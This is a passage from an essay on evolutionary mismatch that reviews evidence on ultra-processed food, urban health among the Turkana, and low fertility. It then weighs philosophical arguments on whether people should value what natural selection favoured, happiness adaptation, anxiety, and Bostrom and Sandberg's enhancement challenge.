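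People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. Over two weeks, the extra calories add up to about 7,100, enough for a little under a kilogram of fat. That roughly matches the 0.7 kg difference in body fat that the researchers measured. Much of the remaining difference in weight was probably water, since people also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

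The food therefore caused the overeating, at least for a fortnight. But Hall's volunteers rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, which *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* counts against the idea that processed food is "hyperpalatable". This is a problem for the simplest version of the exaggerated-stimulus account, which says that people overeat processed food because it tastes unnaturally good. The volunteers ate the processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute, and the solid food in those meals had about 85% more calories per gram. A later trial, *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, compared two diets of almost entirely ultra-processed food, one quick to eat and one slow, and found that eating speed affected calorie intake over two weeks. If modern food exaggerates something, it may be how fast people take in calories. Tough,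 bulky food used to limit that rate, so there was little selection pressure for people to feel full sooner.

Protein is another possible explanation. Hall's volunteers ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, but the processed diet contained slightly less of it per calorie. People who eat until they have had enough protein would therefore eat more of everything else on that diet. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half of the extra calories.

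*Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* criticizes Hall's trial because its two menus differed in more than processing, with ravioli on one and baked cod on the other. Other trials are less clear. The same paper describes a Japanese trial in which men ate 814 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, but the trial included only nine men. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes a trial of 43 men in which calorie intake didn't differ significantly between the diets.

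Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) ran the longest of these trials, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*. They delivered food to 55 overweight adults in England, 50 of them women, who ate each diet for eight weeks. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. Participants lost 2.06% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food, and reported eating about 330 fewer calories a day on the minimally processed diet. The order of the diets affected the result, and in the first eight weeks alone the gap in weight loss was 1.86 percentage points.

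The volunteers lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet, so processing by itself doesn't make people fat. Before the trial they got two thirds of their calories from such food, and the trial gave them a healthier selection of it. Their "bad" LDL cholesterol also fell more on the ultra-processed diet. But they rated the flavour of the minimally processed food lower, and ten people dropped out while eating it, compared with none on the ultra-processed diet. Taste may therefore matter more at home over two months than in a hospital ward over two weeks.

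### Herders, cities and exercise

Feeding trials show what a diet does but can't reproduce a whole change in the way people live. Comparing groups of Turkana in north-west Kenya comes closer. Their ancestors herded animals in the desert for thousands of years, and some Turkana still do, while others have given up herding or moved to cities. *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health* (Lea, Martins and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,226 adults from all three groups. Because the groups share the same ancestry, genetic differences are less likely to explain any differences in their health than they would be in a comparison of Kenyans with Americans.

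| | Herders | Rural, no longer herding | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly use sugar | 3–4% | 38–47% | 95% |
| Health measures beyond the clinical cut-off | 4.0% | 6.8% | 13.4% |

None of the Turkana herders was obese. Rural Turkana who had given up herding ate quite differently, but didn't differ significantly from the herders on any of ten measures, such as blood pressure and body fat. City-dwellers did worse on most of them. Moderate change therefore seems to have done little harm, and the larger change to city life seems to have done more. People who choose to move to a city may differ from those who stay, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

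The Turkana could also be used to test a rival account. *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (Griffiths and Bourrat, 2023) distinguishes evolutionary mismatch from the kind that arises within one life, when a body develops for one set of conditions and then meets another. On that account, Turkana who were born in the desert and moved to the city should be the least healthy. Instead, being born in a crowded area was associated with worse health later in life, wherever the person now lived, so people who had spent their whole lives in cities were at the greatest risk.

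It is harder to say which feature of city life does the harm. Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026) followed up with a study of 3,692 Turkana and 1,119 Orang Asli, the indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia, in *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*. They expected a diet of shop-bought food to be the best predictor of poor health, but in both countries electricity, plumbing and household possessions predicted it better. Electricity and plumbing don't themselves damage arteries, so these measures must stand in for something else, perhaps less walking or more years of access to shops. Diet may also have been a weaker predictor because people had to remember what they ate, which is harder to report accurately than whether a house has a tap.

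Many people would guess that office workers get fat because they sit, whereas human ancestors walked all day. McGrosky, Luke and colleagues (2025), in *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum*, tested this in 4,213 adults from 34 populations, from Hadza hunter-gatherers to Norwegians. They measured energy use using water labelled with rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The labelled hydrogen leaves the body only as water, while the labelled oxygen also leaves in exhaled carbon dioxide, so the difference between the two shows how much fuel the body has burned.

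People in richer countries burned more energy in total because they had bigger bodies. After adjustment for body size, they burned about 6% less than people in the poorest populations, but most of that difference was in the energy the body uses at rest. The energy they spent on activity wasn't significantly lower. Men in the most developed countries had 12.5 percentage points more body fat than hunter-gatherer men, and McGrosky and colleagues estimate that lower energy use accounts for at most about a tenth of such differences. They conclude that most of the rest comes from eating more. In the 25 populations with information about diet, people had more body fat where they ate more ultra-processed food. This snapshot can't prove causation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are fatter because they sit in offices.

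Exercise may still matter for health in other ways. *Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient* finds that Orang Asli who move more tend to be healthier on many measures. So there may well be a mismatch involving exercise, but it probably explains little of the rise in obesity.

### Four explanations of small families

Low fertility is much harder to explain than overeating, because researchers can't keep people in a ward for thirty years to see how many children they have. In *Evolutionary psychology's next challenge*, Li, Yong and van Vugt attribute low fertility, diabetes and depression to evolutionary mismatch. That may be right, but at least four different changes in the environment could be responsible for low fertility.

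The simplest environmental explanation is contraception. If it explains the whole gap, birth rates should fall when reliable contraception arrives. To some extent they do. In Matlab, a district of Bangladesh, health workers began bringing contraceptives to women's homes in half of the villages in 1977, and by 1982 fertility there was about 15% lower than in the other villages. But French birth rates were already falling around 1800, and those of most of western Europe fell between about 1870 and 1930, decades before the pill, largely because couples practised withdrawal or abstained. Contraception gives people a way to have small families but doesn't explain why they want them, and the economist Lant Pritchett found in 1994 that differences in how many children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries.

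A second explanation is that parents evolved to give their children a good start, which has become expensive now that success depends on schooling. If so, families should shrink where schooling becomes more valuable. Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange tested this using the campaign against hookworm that began in the American South around 1910. Children without worms learned more at school, so the campaign made schooling a better investment. School attendance rose most and births fell most where hookworm had been most common.

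The original version of this explanation also predicted that parents with fewer, better-prepared children would have more grandchildren, and the Swedish records contradict it. Its defenders can instead argue that parents still respond to their children's prospects as if success led to more descendants, although it no longer does. This is a proper mismatch claim, but they adopted it after the first version failed, so it needs its own evidence. Parents may also overestimate how much a small family helps a child. Sandra Black and colleagues used twin births in Norway to measure how an unplanned extra child affects siblings' education, and found almost no effect after accounting for birth order.

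The third explanation is about whom people learn from. Lesley Newson and colleagues argued in 2005 that relatives have a genetic interest in encouraging people to have children, while friends, teachers and coworkers don't. As people leave their villages, less of the advice they hear comes from relatives, and large families gradually stop seeming normal. In one of Newson's experiments, women who played a mother gave more encouragement to have children than women who played a friend.

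This account predicts that small families will spread along lines of communication, even where incomes stay the same, and several findings support this. In Belgium, birth rates fell at different times on either side of the border between French and Dutch speakers. In Brazil, Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues found that births fell as the Globo television network reached new areas. In Globo's soap operas, 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had one. In 22 rural Polish communities, Heidi Colleran and colleagues found that the average schooling of the women in a community had a larger effect on the decline in family size than a woman's own schooling. The account doesn't explain why the idea that spread was to have fewer children, when films and neighbours could equally have made large families fashionable.

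Status competition might fill that gap. If people want to rank above their neighbours, and rank depends on degrees, houses and children's exam results, then each family that spends more pushes others to spend more too. Fertility should then be lowest where this competition is fiercest, and higher incomes shouldn't raise it. This fits South Korea, where parents spend heavily on private tutoring and the fertility rate in 2024 was about 0.75 children per woman. Seongeun Kim, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum estimate that Korean fertility would be 28% higher if parents didn't care how their children's education compared with other children's. Their estimate comes from an economic model fitted to Korean data, so it shows that the explanation could be important but doesn't show that it is true.

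*Socioeconomic status effects on health vary* reports that wealthier Turkana herders have more surviving children than poorer ones, while wealthier Turkana in the cities have fewer. So wealth has opposite results for people of the same ancestry, depending on where they live. This fits the investment and status accounts equally well. One way to tell them apart would be to see how family size changes when a government pays for everyone's tutoring. Parents who only want their children well educated could then afford a larger family, but parents who want their children ahead of others would have to find something else to spend on.

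Li and colleagues add a fifth possibility, that crowding makes people delay having children because it signals intense competition. Bangladesh doesn't fit this idea well, because it was already one of the most crowded countries in the early 1970s, when women there averaged more than six children.

These explanations can all be partly true. The best evidence about why parents started to want smaller families comes from hookworm, and the best evidence about how that wish spread comes from soap operas and language borders. On any of these accounts, the desire for few children comes from older desires, such as wanting one's children to do well or wanting to fit in, and is not an adaptation to modern life. Under modern conditions, those older desires lead to fewer descendants.

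### Will selection close the gap?

If small families are a mismatch, selection should eventually correct it. Robin Hanson predicts a strong form of this, in which our descendants will value having descendants directly. Simple arithmetic shows how that would work.

Take ten women, of whom two have no children, three have one, three have two and two have three. They have 15 children in all, or 1.5 each. But six of those 15 children grew up in families of three, six in families of two and only three as only children, so the average child comes from a family of 2.2. If children carry on a fraction k of their family's difference from the average, through genes or upbringing, the next generation will average

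1.5 + k × (2.2 − 1.5)

children each. The table shows what happens if the difference of 0.7 stays constant, a generation takes 30 years, and 2.1 children are enough to replace a couple.

| k | Rise per generation | Time to reach 2.1 | Smallest generation, compared with today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | about 260 years | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | about 130 years | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | about 65 years | 59% |

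In rich countries, the correlation between the size of the family people grow up in and the size of the family they go on to have is usually between 0.1 and 0.2, which points to the first two rows. In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page added inherited fertility to the United Nations' population model. In the resulting projections, birth rates rose again in countries that had completed the fall to small families, instead of settling at a low level, and the forecast for world population went up.

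There is some evidence that genes influence childbearing. Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues compared Danish twins and found that genes affected family size, more strongly in some generations than in others. On Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, Emmanuel Milot and colleagues found that women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 between 1799 and 1940, and that part of the change was probably genetic. But these women lived before modern contraception, in a small community where nearly everyone married and had large families.

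The main objection is that selection works only if the same genes stay advantageous. Felix Tropf and colleagues looked for genetic influences on number of children in seven populations. When they pooled the populations, up to 75% of the influence found within each one disappeared, whereas none disappeared for height. This suggests that the genes that lead to large families often differ between times and places. For example, a variant that makes people careless with contraceptives would stop affecting family size once they could have an implant.

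Culture can also change faster than inheritance can respond. Martin Kolk and colleagues modelled a society in which people copy ways of life from their parents and from others. Fertility recovered if only one low-fertility way of life appeared, but it could stay low if new ones kept arriving. A high-fertility community also needs to keep enough of its children to grow. If women in a religious community average four children, and 60% of those children stay and have equally large families, the community grows by about 14% a generation (4 × 0.6 / 2.1 = 1.14, where 2.1 is the replacement rate). If only 40% stay, it shrinks by about a quarter. The Amish keep most of their children and double in number about every twenty years. But among the Hutterites, a similar group, fertility fell from more than ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century to about half that by the end of the century.

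A rebound is therefore plausible over several generations. But the forecasts assume that whatever produces large families today will keep doing so for a century or more, and the recent past gives little reason to expect that.

### How mismatch claims go wrong

Some people who appeal to mismatch decide that a modern habit is bad and then imagine ancestors who did the opposite. Living foragers and herders are a better guide, but Lea and colleagues stress that these groups are not ancestral populations, and that no human group has ever matched its environment perfectly. The herding Turkana get 62% of their calories from milk, mostly from animals that nobody had domesticated 12,000 years ago. They have some of the healthiest hearts researchers have measured, although a strict believer in Stone Age diets should expect them to be ill.

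Modern conditions aren't necessarily harmful, though some people assume they are. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* grants that industry has brought great benefits, but concludes from evidence about pollution, stress and declining reproductive health that it has reduced human fitness. That conclusion leaves out the fall in child mortality, which any loss of fitness has to be weighed against. Before industrialisation, nearly half of all children died before they grew up, so a woman who gave birth five times might raise two or three. The world's population has grown about eightfold since 1800.

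Evidence can also fit a mismatch claim without supporting it. Li and colleagues describe two accounts of depression after childbirth. The mismatch account is that new mothers now lack the help from relatives, sunshine, exercise and fish oils that used to protect them. The other account treats depression as an adaptation that makes a mother invest less in a baby when conditions are bad, for instance when she has no help or the baby is ill. Both accounts predict the finding that mothers without support are more depressed, so it doesn't favor either one. Fish oil is a better test because it has a role only in the mismatch account. When Maria Makrides and colleagues gave fish oil or dummy capsules to about 2,400 pregnant Australian women, the fish oil didn't significantly reduce depression. This result counts against one of the causes proposed in the mismatch account, but the others could still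 contribute.

It would be easy to cheat when testing whether a mismatch explains anxiety more generally. Li and colleagues warn that anxiety may come from a mechanism that is working properly, in which case there is no mismatch. Someone who blames modern life for their anxiety should therefore name the part they mean and predict what would happen without it. If they blame reading the news on their phone, they can stop for a month. If they are just as anxious at the end, they should not blame artificial light instead and count the theory as confirmed.

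## Asking whether selection's standard is one you should share

Suppose a woman wants only one child and has read all the evidence. Her wish is probably not an adaptation, modern conditions explain why she has it, and acting on it will leave her with fewer descendants. She still doesn't know whether to have a second child. To get an answer from the biology, she needs a reason to believe the normative claim that people ought to want what selection favoured.

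### Hume's gap and Moore's open question

In 1740 David Hume complained that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. His complaint also applies to arguments that move from what selection favored to what people ought to want.

1. Premises that only describe the world cannot establish what anyone ought to do.
2. The facts about selection only describe the world: which variants spread, and why.
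3. So the facts about selection cannot establish what anyone ought to want.

Someone who says "selection favoured large families, so you should want one" has left out the normative premise that you should want what selection favoured. That premise could be true, but its support would have to come from outside biology.

A tempting shortcut is to say that "good" simply means "favoured by selection". G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the standard reply.

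1. If two expressions mean the same thing, nobody who understands both can seriously wonder whether what fits one fits the other. No English speaker wonders whether bachelors are unmarried.
2. People who understand both expressions can seriously wonder whether something that selection favoured is good.
3. So the two expressions don't mean the same thing.

"Good" and "favoured by selection" could refer to the same property even though they differ in meaning. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning too, and chemists still discovered that water is H₂O. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) describes value naturalism, the view that goodness might turn out to be some natural property in the same way. But chemists accepted H₂O because it explained how water behaves, and "favoured by selection" is bad at explaining what people confidently call good. For example, male lions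 that take over a pride often kill the cubs, and selection favours this because the mothers are soon ready to breed again. *Arguments from Nature* (de Sousa, 1980) quotes T. H. Huxley's observation that people's immoral sentiments evolved just as their moral ones did, so both have equal natural sanction.

Others have tried to support the normative claim with the idea of progress. The philosopher Michael Ruse thinks traditional evolutionary ethics has more merit than its critics allow, but that it fails when its defenders try to justify it. They always argue that evolution is progressive and that people should therefore help it along, which assumes a standard of progress that they haven't defended. De Sousa points out that if the standard is long-term survival, humans so far rank well below rats, sharks and cockroaches. And a species that survives by adapting becomes a different species, so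 the original species no longer exists.

Biology can still help people who already want something work out how to get it, what drawbacks it will have and whether it is possible. Cosmides and Tooby (2004), in *Knowing Thyself*, accept that "ought" does not follow from "is", but argue that anyone who wants a fairer workplace should know how people reason about trade and detect cheats. The drawbacks matter too. Many Israeli kibbutzim once had children sleep in communal houses away from their parents. Mothers in particular pushed to have them home, and by the late 1990s the practice had almost disappeared. This shows that the communal houses had drawbacks, though it doesn't prove that they were wrong.

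Impossibility is the strongest of these considerations, because nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. De Sousa warns that it rarely applies, since something very unlikely to succeed may still be worth attempting. In *Is Evolved Human Nature an Obstacle to Moral Progress?*, Buchanan and Powell use the term "evoconservatives" for people who argue that evolved human nature seriously limits moral progress, especially progress that extends moral concern to more people. If evoconservatives show only that such progress is hard, and not that it is impossible, it may still be worth attempting.

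### Arnhart's natural desires

Larry Arnhart accepts that values don't come from the facts of selection alone. He thinks the good is the desirable, and that evolution matters because it gave people the desires they have. His essay in The New Atlantis lists twenty that he finds in every society, including a complete life, parental care, friendship, social ranking, beauty, wealth and intellectual understanding. For him, a good life satisfies these desires over its whole length. His argument is consistent with Hume because it starts from a premise about value. It also has some appeal, since a theory of the good life seems of little use if it recommends a life that nobody could want.

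But Arnhart's list of desires also includes war. Desires conflict, and he needs a way to decide which should take priority. De Sousa raises the problem more generally by noting that people often want their desires to be different. A smoker wants a cigarette and wants not to want one, and both desires are natural enough. Arnhart can reply that practical reasoning is on his list too, and that people use it to arrange their desires over a lifetime. That is sensible, but people are then using reasoning to decide what to do, and the evolutionary origin of their desires no longer plays a part in the argument.

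The woman who wants one child has no reason to worry by Arnhart's standard, because she desires to care for a child and will do so. Adopting a child would also satisfy that desire, since Arnhart counts adoptive attachments.

### Kass on repugnance

Leon Kass, who later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, defended a different kind of deference in a 1997 essay against human cloning, "The Wisdom of Repugnance". He granted that revulsion is not an argument, but thought that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom people cannot fully put into words. Hardly anyone can fully justify their horror at incest between father and daughter, or at eating human flesh, but Kass did not think this made the horror less trustworthy.

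Kass did not base this on natural selection, but his position is easy to combine with the design claim. Disgust at incest plausibly evolved because close inbreeding produces sicker children, and it worked without anyone knowing genetics. To test what happens when that reason is missing, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception and come to no harm. Many condemned the pair, and kept doing so after they had run out of reasons. Kass would say that the students knew something they couldn't express. A simpler explanation is that sex between siblings triggers disgust whether or not they use contraception.

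The case for trusting disgust is weaker for cloning, because our ancestors never encountered it. Disgust at cloning must come from its resemblance to something else, or from culture, and cultural disgust has a poor record. When Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between black and white people, in 1958, 4% approved, compared with 94% in 2021. Someone who feels repugnance has a reason to look for a harm they may have missed, but if they look carefully and find none, the feeling should count for much less.

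### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson is concerned with cultures more than individuals. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car on a winding road, which crashes sooner the faster it goes and the worse it steers. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly, and war, famine and disease soon removed any that adopted harmful norms. Today the world economy doubles in under twenty years, activists change norms quickly, a single elite culture has replaced most of the variety, and cultures rarely die. He concludes that norms individuals can't easily change alone have probably been drifting away from what is adaptive, and he takes low fertility as the clearest sign.

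He answers people who don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive by saying that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through their long-term lineage needs it to last. This is a much better argument than the blunt normative claim because it appeals to something the listener may already want. A culture that averages 1.5 children per woman, needs 2.1 to hold steady, and recruits nobody would shrink to (1.5/2.1)¹⁰, or about 3.5%, of its original size after ten generations.

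By the same arithmetic, a culture can still keep its size if four people join from outside for every ten children raised inside. Liberal cities have long grown in roughly this way. Hanson worries that the supply of outsiders will run out once everyone has joined the same culture except groups like the Amish, whose children stay in the group.

The argument also applies only to goals that depend on a lineage. Someone who wants to prove a theorem or look after a sick friend can succeed and leave no descendants. And a lineage can survive without keeping what its founders cared about. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic discussion of Hanson's view, points to a suspicious circle. People want to preserve parts of their culture in defiance of selection, but on Hanson's account that defiance is killing the culture. The paper suggests that if the aim is to protect truth-seeking through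 a dark age, building something like monasteries might be easier than reviving cultural evolution.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem, since selection between cultures would be working as usual if the Amish replaced modern liberals. In what is evidently his reply, Hanson agrees that the point is to save things we value about our own culture, and says he talks about the outside view to show people that their culture is under threat. He is then using selection to warn people, while relying on the values they already hold. The title of Hanson's October 2026 post, "Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality", suggests a stronger recommendation, which would need a stronger argument.

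Low fertility may not even be a warning about values. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, describes estimates made with Patrick Norrick that attribute it to the costs of modern life, which make childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. If the estimates are right, parents could value children as much as their grandparents did and still have fewer. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, instead attribute low fertility mainly to changed norms about work, parenting, gender and leisure, which have made parenthood less central to adult life. Their explanation is fairly close to Hanson's.

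Arnhart judges a way of life by whether it satisfies human desires and Hanson by whether it is adaptive, so they can disagree about the same life. A couple with one child, good friends and interesting work do very well by Arnhart's standard, but Hanson sees their way of life as a symptom of maladaptation. A strict sect whose women have seven children each and may not study does well by Hanson's standard but poorly by Arnhart's, because many of its members cannot satisfy their desire for intellectual understanding. So someone who says that "nature" supports a way of life has to say which standard they mean.

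### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolution can also be used to attack values. Street uses it to argue against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or would think after reflection. She begins with judgements that people accept almost everywhere, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favours. A creature with the opposite values would attack its young and run off cliffs, and would leave few descendants. Street thinks selection shaped cruder inclinations, some of which chimpanzees share, and that human judgements grew out of those. She doesn't suppose that selection wrote moral opinions into people's genes. If people had evolved more like lions, they would probably object less to infanticide.

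A realist must then say how selection's influence is related to the moral truth, and Street thinks that both possible answers fail.

- **There is no relation.** Selection then pushed people towards whatever helped them reproduce. This is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might arrive, but only by luck, so most of our values are probably wrong. Careful reflection doesn't help, because people can test a value only against their other values, and selection shaped those too.
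- **Selection favoured people who could see the moral truth.** Street calls this the tracking account, which has nothing to do with the tracking claim about desires and descendants. She treats it as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a simpler one beats it. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children had more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was correct. This explains the feeling without any moral truths, much as biologists explain why a hand jerks back from a hot stove.

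With eyesight, by contrast, selection favored rough accuracy, because seeing a cliff edge is an advantage only if there is a cliff.

Realists have replied to both parts. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed. David Enoch accepts that selection didn't favor values for being true, but says that the values it produced could match the truth anyway. If survival is at least somewhat good, then the survival-promoting values that selection gave people are roughly correct, and the match isn't a coincidence. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes one normative claim and argues that realists have a tenable answer whether it is true or false.

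The obvious objection to Enoch's reply is that "survival is good" is itself one of the values in question. Enoch can answer that nobody can check their eyesight without using their senses either. This answer keeps realism defensible, but it won't persuade anyone who has started to doubt whether survival is good.

Another common reply is that the dilemma proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a handout for a 2011 philosophy course, argues that selection also shaped people's sense of what counts as a reason to believe something. If Street's argument works, what the evidence supports would also depend on our attitudes, which is much harder to accept.

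Street avoids the dilemma by giving up realism. If what someone has reason to do depends on what they would value after reflection, there is no independent truth that evolved values could fail to match. Evolved values can then be good if they survive reflection, but the fact that they evolved doesn't count further in their favor.

None of this helps someone who wants to use evolution to discredit one particular desire. A childless man who prefers sleep, travel and quiet evenings might tell his sister, a mother of four, that her love of babies is just a product of her genes. But selection also shaped the liking for rest and novelty, so if an evolved origin discredits her desire, it discredits his equally. The same objection applies to someone who dismisses every desire as a mere product of the genes and concludes that only descendants matter, because caring about one's descendants is about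 as evolved as a value can be. To favour one desire over another, a critic has to find a difference between them, such as that one rests on a false belief or makes its owner miserable.

### Why satisfaction fades

Happiness is a good test case for whether to share selection's standard, because nearly everyone wants it and there is a worked-out theory of why selection would make it hard to keep. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument that helps people choose between actions. In their model, happiness can go only so high and so low, and people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

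Suppose a forager can choose between a plan that yields 100 pieces of fruit on average and one that yields 95, each with a standard deviation of 10 because of luck. Her happiness runs from 0 to 1, and she can't notice differences smaller than 0.05. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 200 pieces, the plans give her an average happiness of 0.5 and 0.475, and she can't tell which is better. If she is instead happy whenever she gets more than 97.5 pieces and unhappy otherwise, the better plan makes her happy 60% of the time and the worse one 40%, a difference she can easily notice. Rayo and Becker prove that a sharp step like this is the best design under their assumptions, though a gentler S-shaped curve replaces it if extreme feelings are physically taxing.

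Then she moves to a richer valley, where the plans yield 200 and 195. With the old step, both plans make her happy almost every day, so she has no reason to prefer the better one. The step has to move to 197.5 to be useful again. She is then happy 60% of the time, as before, even though she has twice as much fruit.

In the model the benchmark moves to whatever a well-informed observer would expect the person to achieve. If luck persists from one day to the next and neighbours share the same conditions, it is

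benchmark = own result yesterday + neighbours' result today − neighbours' result yesterday

Someone gathers 10 pieces every day and sees the neighbours go from 10 to 15. That day the person's benchmark is 10 + 15 − 10 = 15, and they feel bad. The next day the benchmark is 10 + 15 − 15 = 10, and the envy has passed. So people in the model get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own.

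A person who understands this might try to get around it by holding back now to enjoy more later. That works if the benchmark depends on past results, but not if it depends on what the person knows they could have achieved.

The evidence only partly fits the model. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, in which 22 American lottery winners rated their happiness at 4.00 out of 5 and a comparison group at 3.82, a difference that could be chance. People paralysed in accidents averaged 2.96, which contradicts the claim, often made in popular accounts, that they had simply returned to normal. The groups were tiny, and nobody had measured their happiness before the wins or accidents.

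Later studies are much better. Andrew Clark and colleagues used twenty yearly rounds of a German survey and found that life satisfaction returned to its earlier level after marriage, the birth of a child, and even widowhood. Men who stayed unemployed hardly adapted. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the gain showed no sign of wearing off. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

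The Swedish results are evidence against the view that money never makes a lasting difference. They are weaker evidence against Rayo and Becker's model, because it is about feelings, and people judging their lives as a whole may just notice that they have more money. The lasting misery of unemployment is harder for the model to explain, because a benchmark that follows expectations should have fallen to match people's new circumstances. The model is a plausible explanation of why some pleasures fade, but it exaggerates how completely they do.

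Where people's benchmark for happiness moves, discontent is weaker evidence that they chose badly. A woman who feels restless a year after her promotion may conclude that she chose the wrong career, but a moving benchmark would make her restless in the right career too. Average happiness is likewise a doubtful measure of how well a society suits human nature, an idea that Cato Unbound's *The Artificiality of Happiness* (2007) discusses with some sympathy and some doubts. In *Biological welfare economics*, Burnham and Phelan (2023) raise a similar objection to economists who judge societies by self-reported happiness, since selection shaped feelings to promote relative reproductive success.

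Selection did not favor lasting contentment, because a contented forager stops comparing plans, but a person can still reasonably value it for its own sake. Bostrom and Sandberg call such a difference between what selection favored and what people value "value discordance."

### The wish to be less anxious

In his essay, Arnhart argues against treating distress with drugs. He writes that emotional suffering is "almost always a signal that something is wrong", and that a pill mutes the signal but leaves the problem in place. He also doubts that Prozac does much more than a placebo. But a 2018 review of 522 trials by Andrea Cipriani and colleagues found that all 21 antidepressants it covered worked better than placebo for major depression, though the average benefit was modest.

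His main argument has a more basic flaw, because a well-designed alarm can be wrong nearly every time it goes off. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares anxiety to a smoke detector. If running from a noise lowers fitness by 1 unit and failing to run from a lion lowers it by 1,000, selection favours running whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 alarms in 1,000 are false.

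This threshold can be wrong for someone today because of a mismatch between past and present dangers. If the worst likely outcome is an unpleasant meeting that does 10 units of harm, it is worth panicking only when the chance is above 1 in 10, and a person with the old threshold panics at risks a hundred times too small. But the threshold could be wrong for her even if she still lived among lions. Selection shaped it through panic's effect on the number of descendants, but she also has to feel the panic. If she puts the full harm of panicking at 20 units instead of 1, she should want an alarm that goes off only above 1 in 50. She would then, without any mistake about biology, accept a somewhat higher risk of being eaten in exchange for calmer days.

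Learning that anxiety is an adaptation gives an anxious person a reason to find out what her anxiety is about before she tries to reduce it. If she is anxious because she is in debt, Arnhart is right that a pill won't pay off the debt. If she has looked for a cause and found none, or has already done what she can, she has nothing more to learn from the anxiety.

Treatment can reduce anxiety without numbing people to real problems. Cognitive behavioural therapy trains people to test their fears against what actually happens, which makes their anxiety better matched to real danger as well as weaker. Eva van Dis and colleagues pooled 69 trials in 2020 and found that people who had the therapy were generally still less anxious than comparison groups up to a year after it ended, though the evidence beyond a year is thinner. People who take medication can also keep paying attention to what worries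 them. For example, someone who takes a pill for anxiety about debt can still open the bank's letters.

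## Running the whole check, and scoring it on past cases

Someone who wants to change a desire can consider its history, present effects and value together by using Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? They devised the question for drugs, implants and genes, but it works for desires too. In 2008 they applied it to several medical examples, and later evidence shows how accurate their judgments were.

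### Three good answers

Bostrom and Sandberg call something an enhancement if it makes part of a healthy person work better than normal or gives them a new ability. Such an enhancement can be worthless. Few people, for example, would want sweat glands that produced more sweat in the heat. Bostrom and Sandberg intend the challenge to pick out the enhancements that would leave people better off overall. There are three kinds of good answer to it.

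One good answer is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and in newborns it uses 60%. An ancestor whose brain burned more fuel would have needed more food when food was often short. People with plenty of food can eat the extra calories, so this answer works for a treatment that gives them more mental energy by burning more fuel. Drugs that let people sleep less are harder to justify. The same answer would work if sleep only saved energy, but sleep has other functions that nobody fully understands, and people may need those as much as ever.

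Bostrom and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to placebos. If believing you have been treated helps you recover, why doesn't the body recover that fast anyway? One possible reason is that fighting illness takes a lot of energy. The body's energy use rises by 13% for each degree Celsius of fever, so the body may limit its response until there are signs of food, safety and care, which a visit from a doctor can supply. People who are already safe and well fed might benefit from a treatment that triggered the response more easily. The treatment would have to be mild, though, because the risk that the immune system will attack the body's own tissues hasn't fallen along with the risk of hunger.

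A second answer is value discordance, meaning that selection favoured one thing and people value another. A mediocre mechanic could never design a BMW but could turn one into a container for collecting rain, and someone who needed water would call that an improvement.

The last answer is that selection couldn't produce the change, or hasn't had time to. No animal has a titanium skeleton, however useful one might be, because living cells can't build it. Bostrom and Sandberg add that this answer holds only if selection had no other route to the same effect. Cells may be unable to make the molecule in a new drug, but if they could easily make a different molecule that did the same job, we still need to explain why they don't.

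### Why a missing cost is a warning

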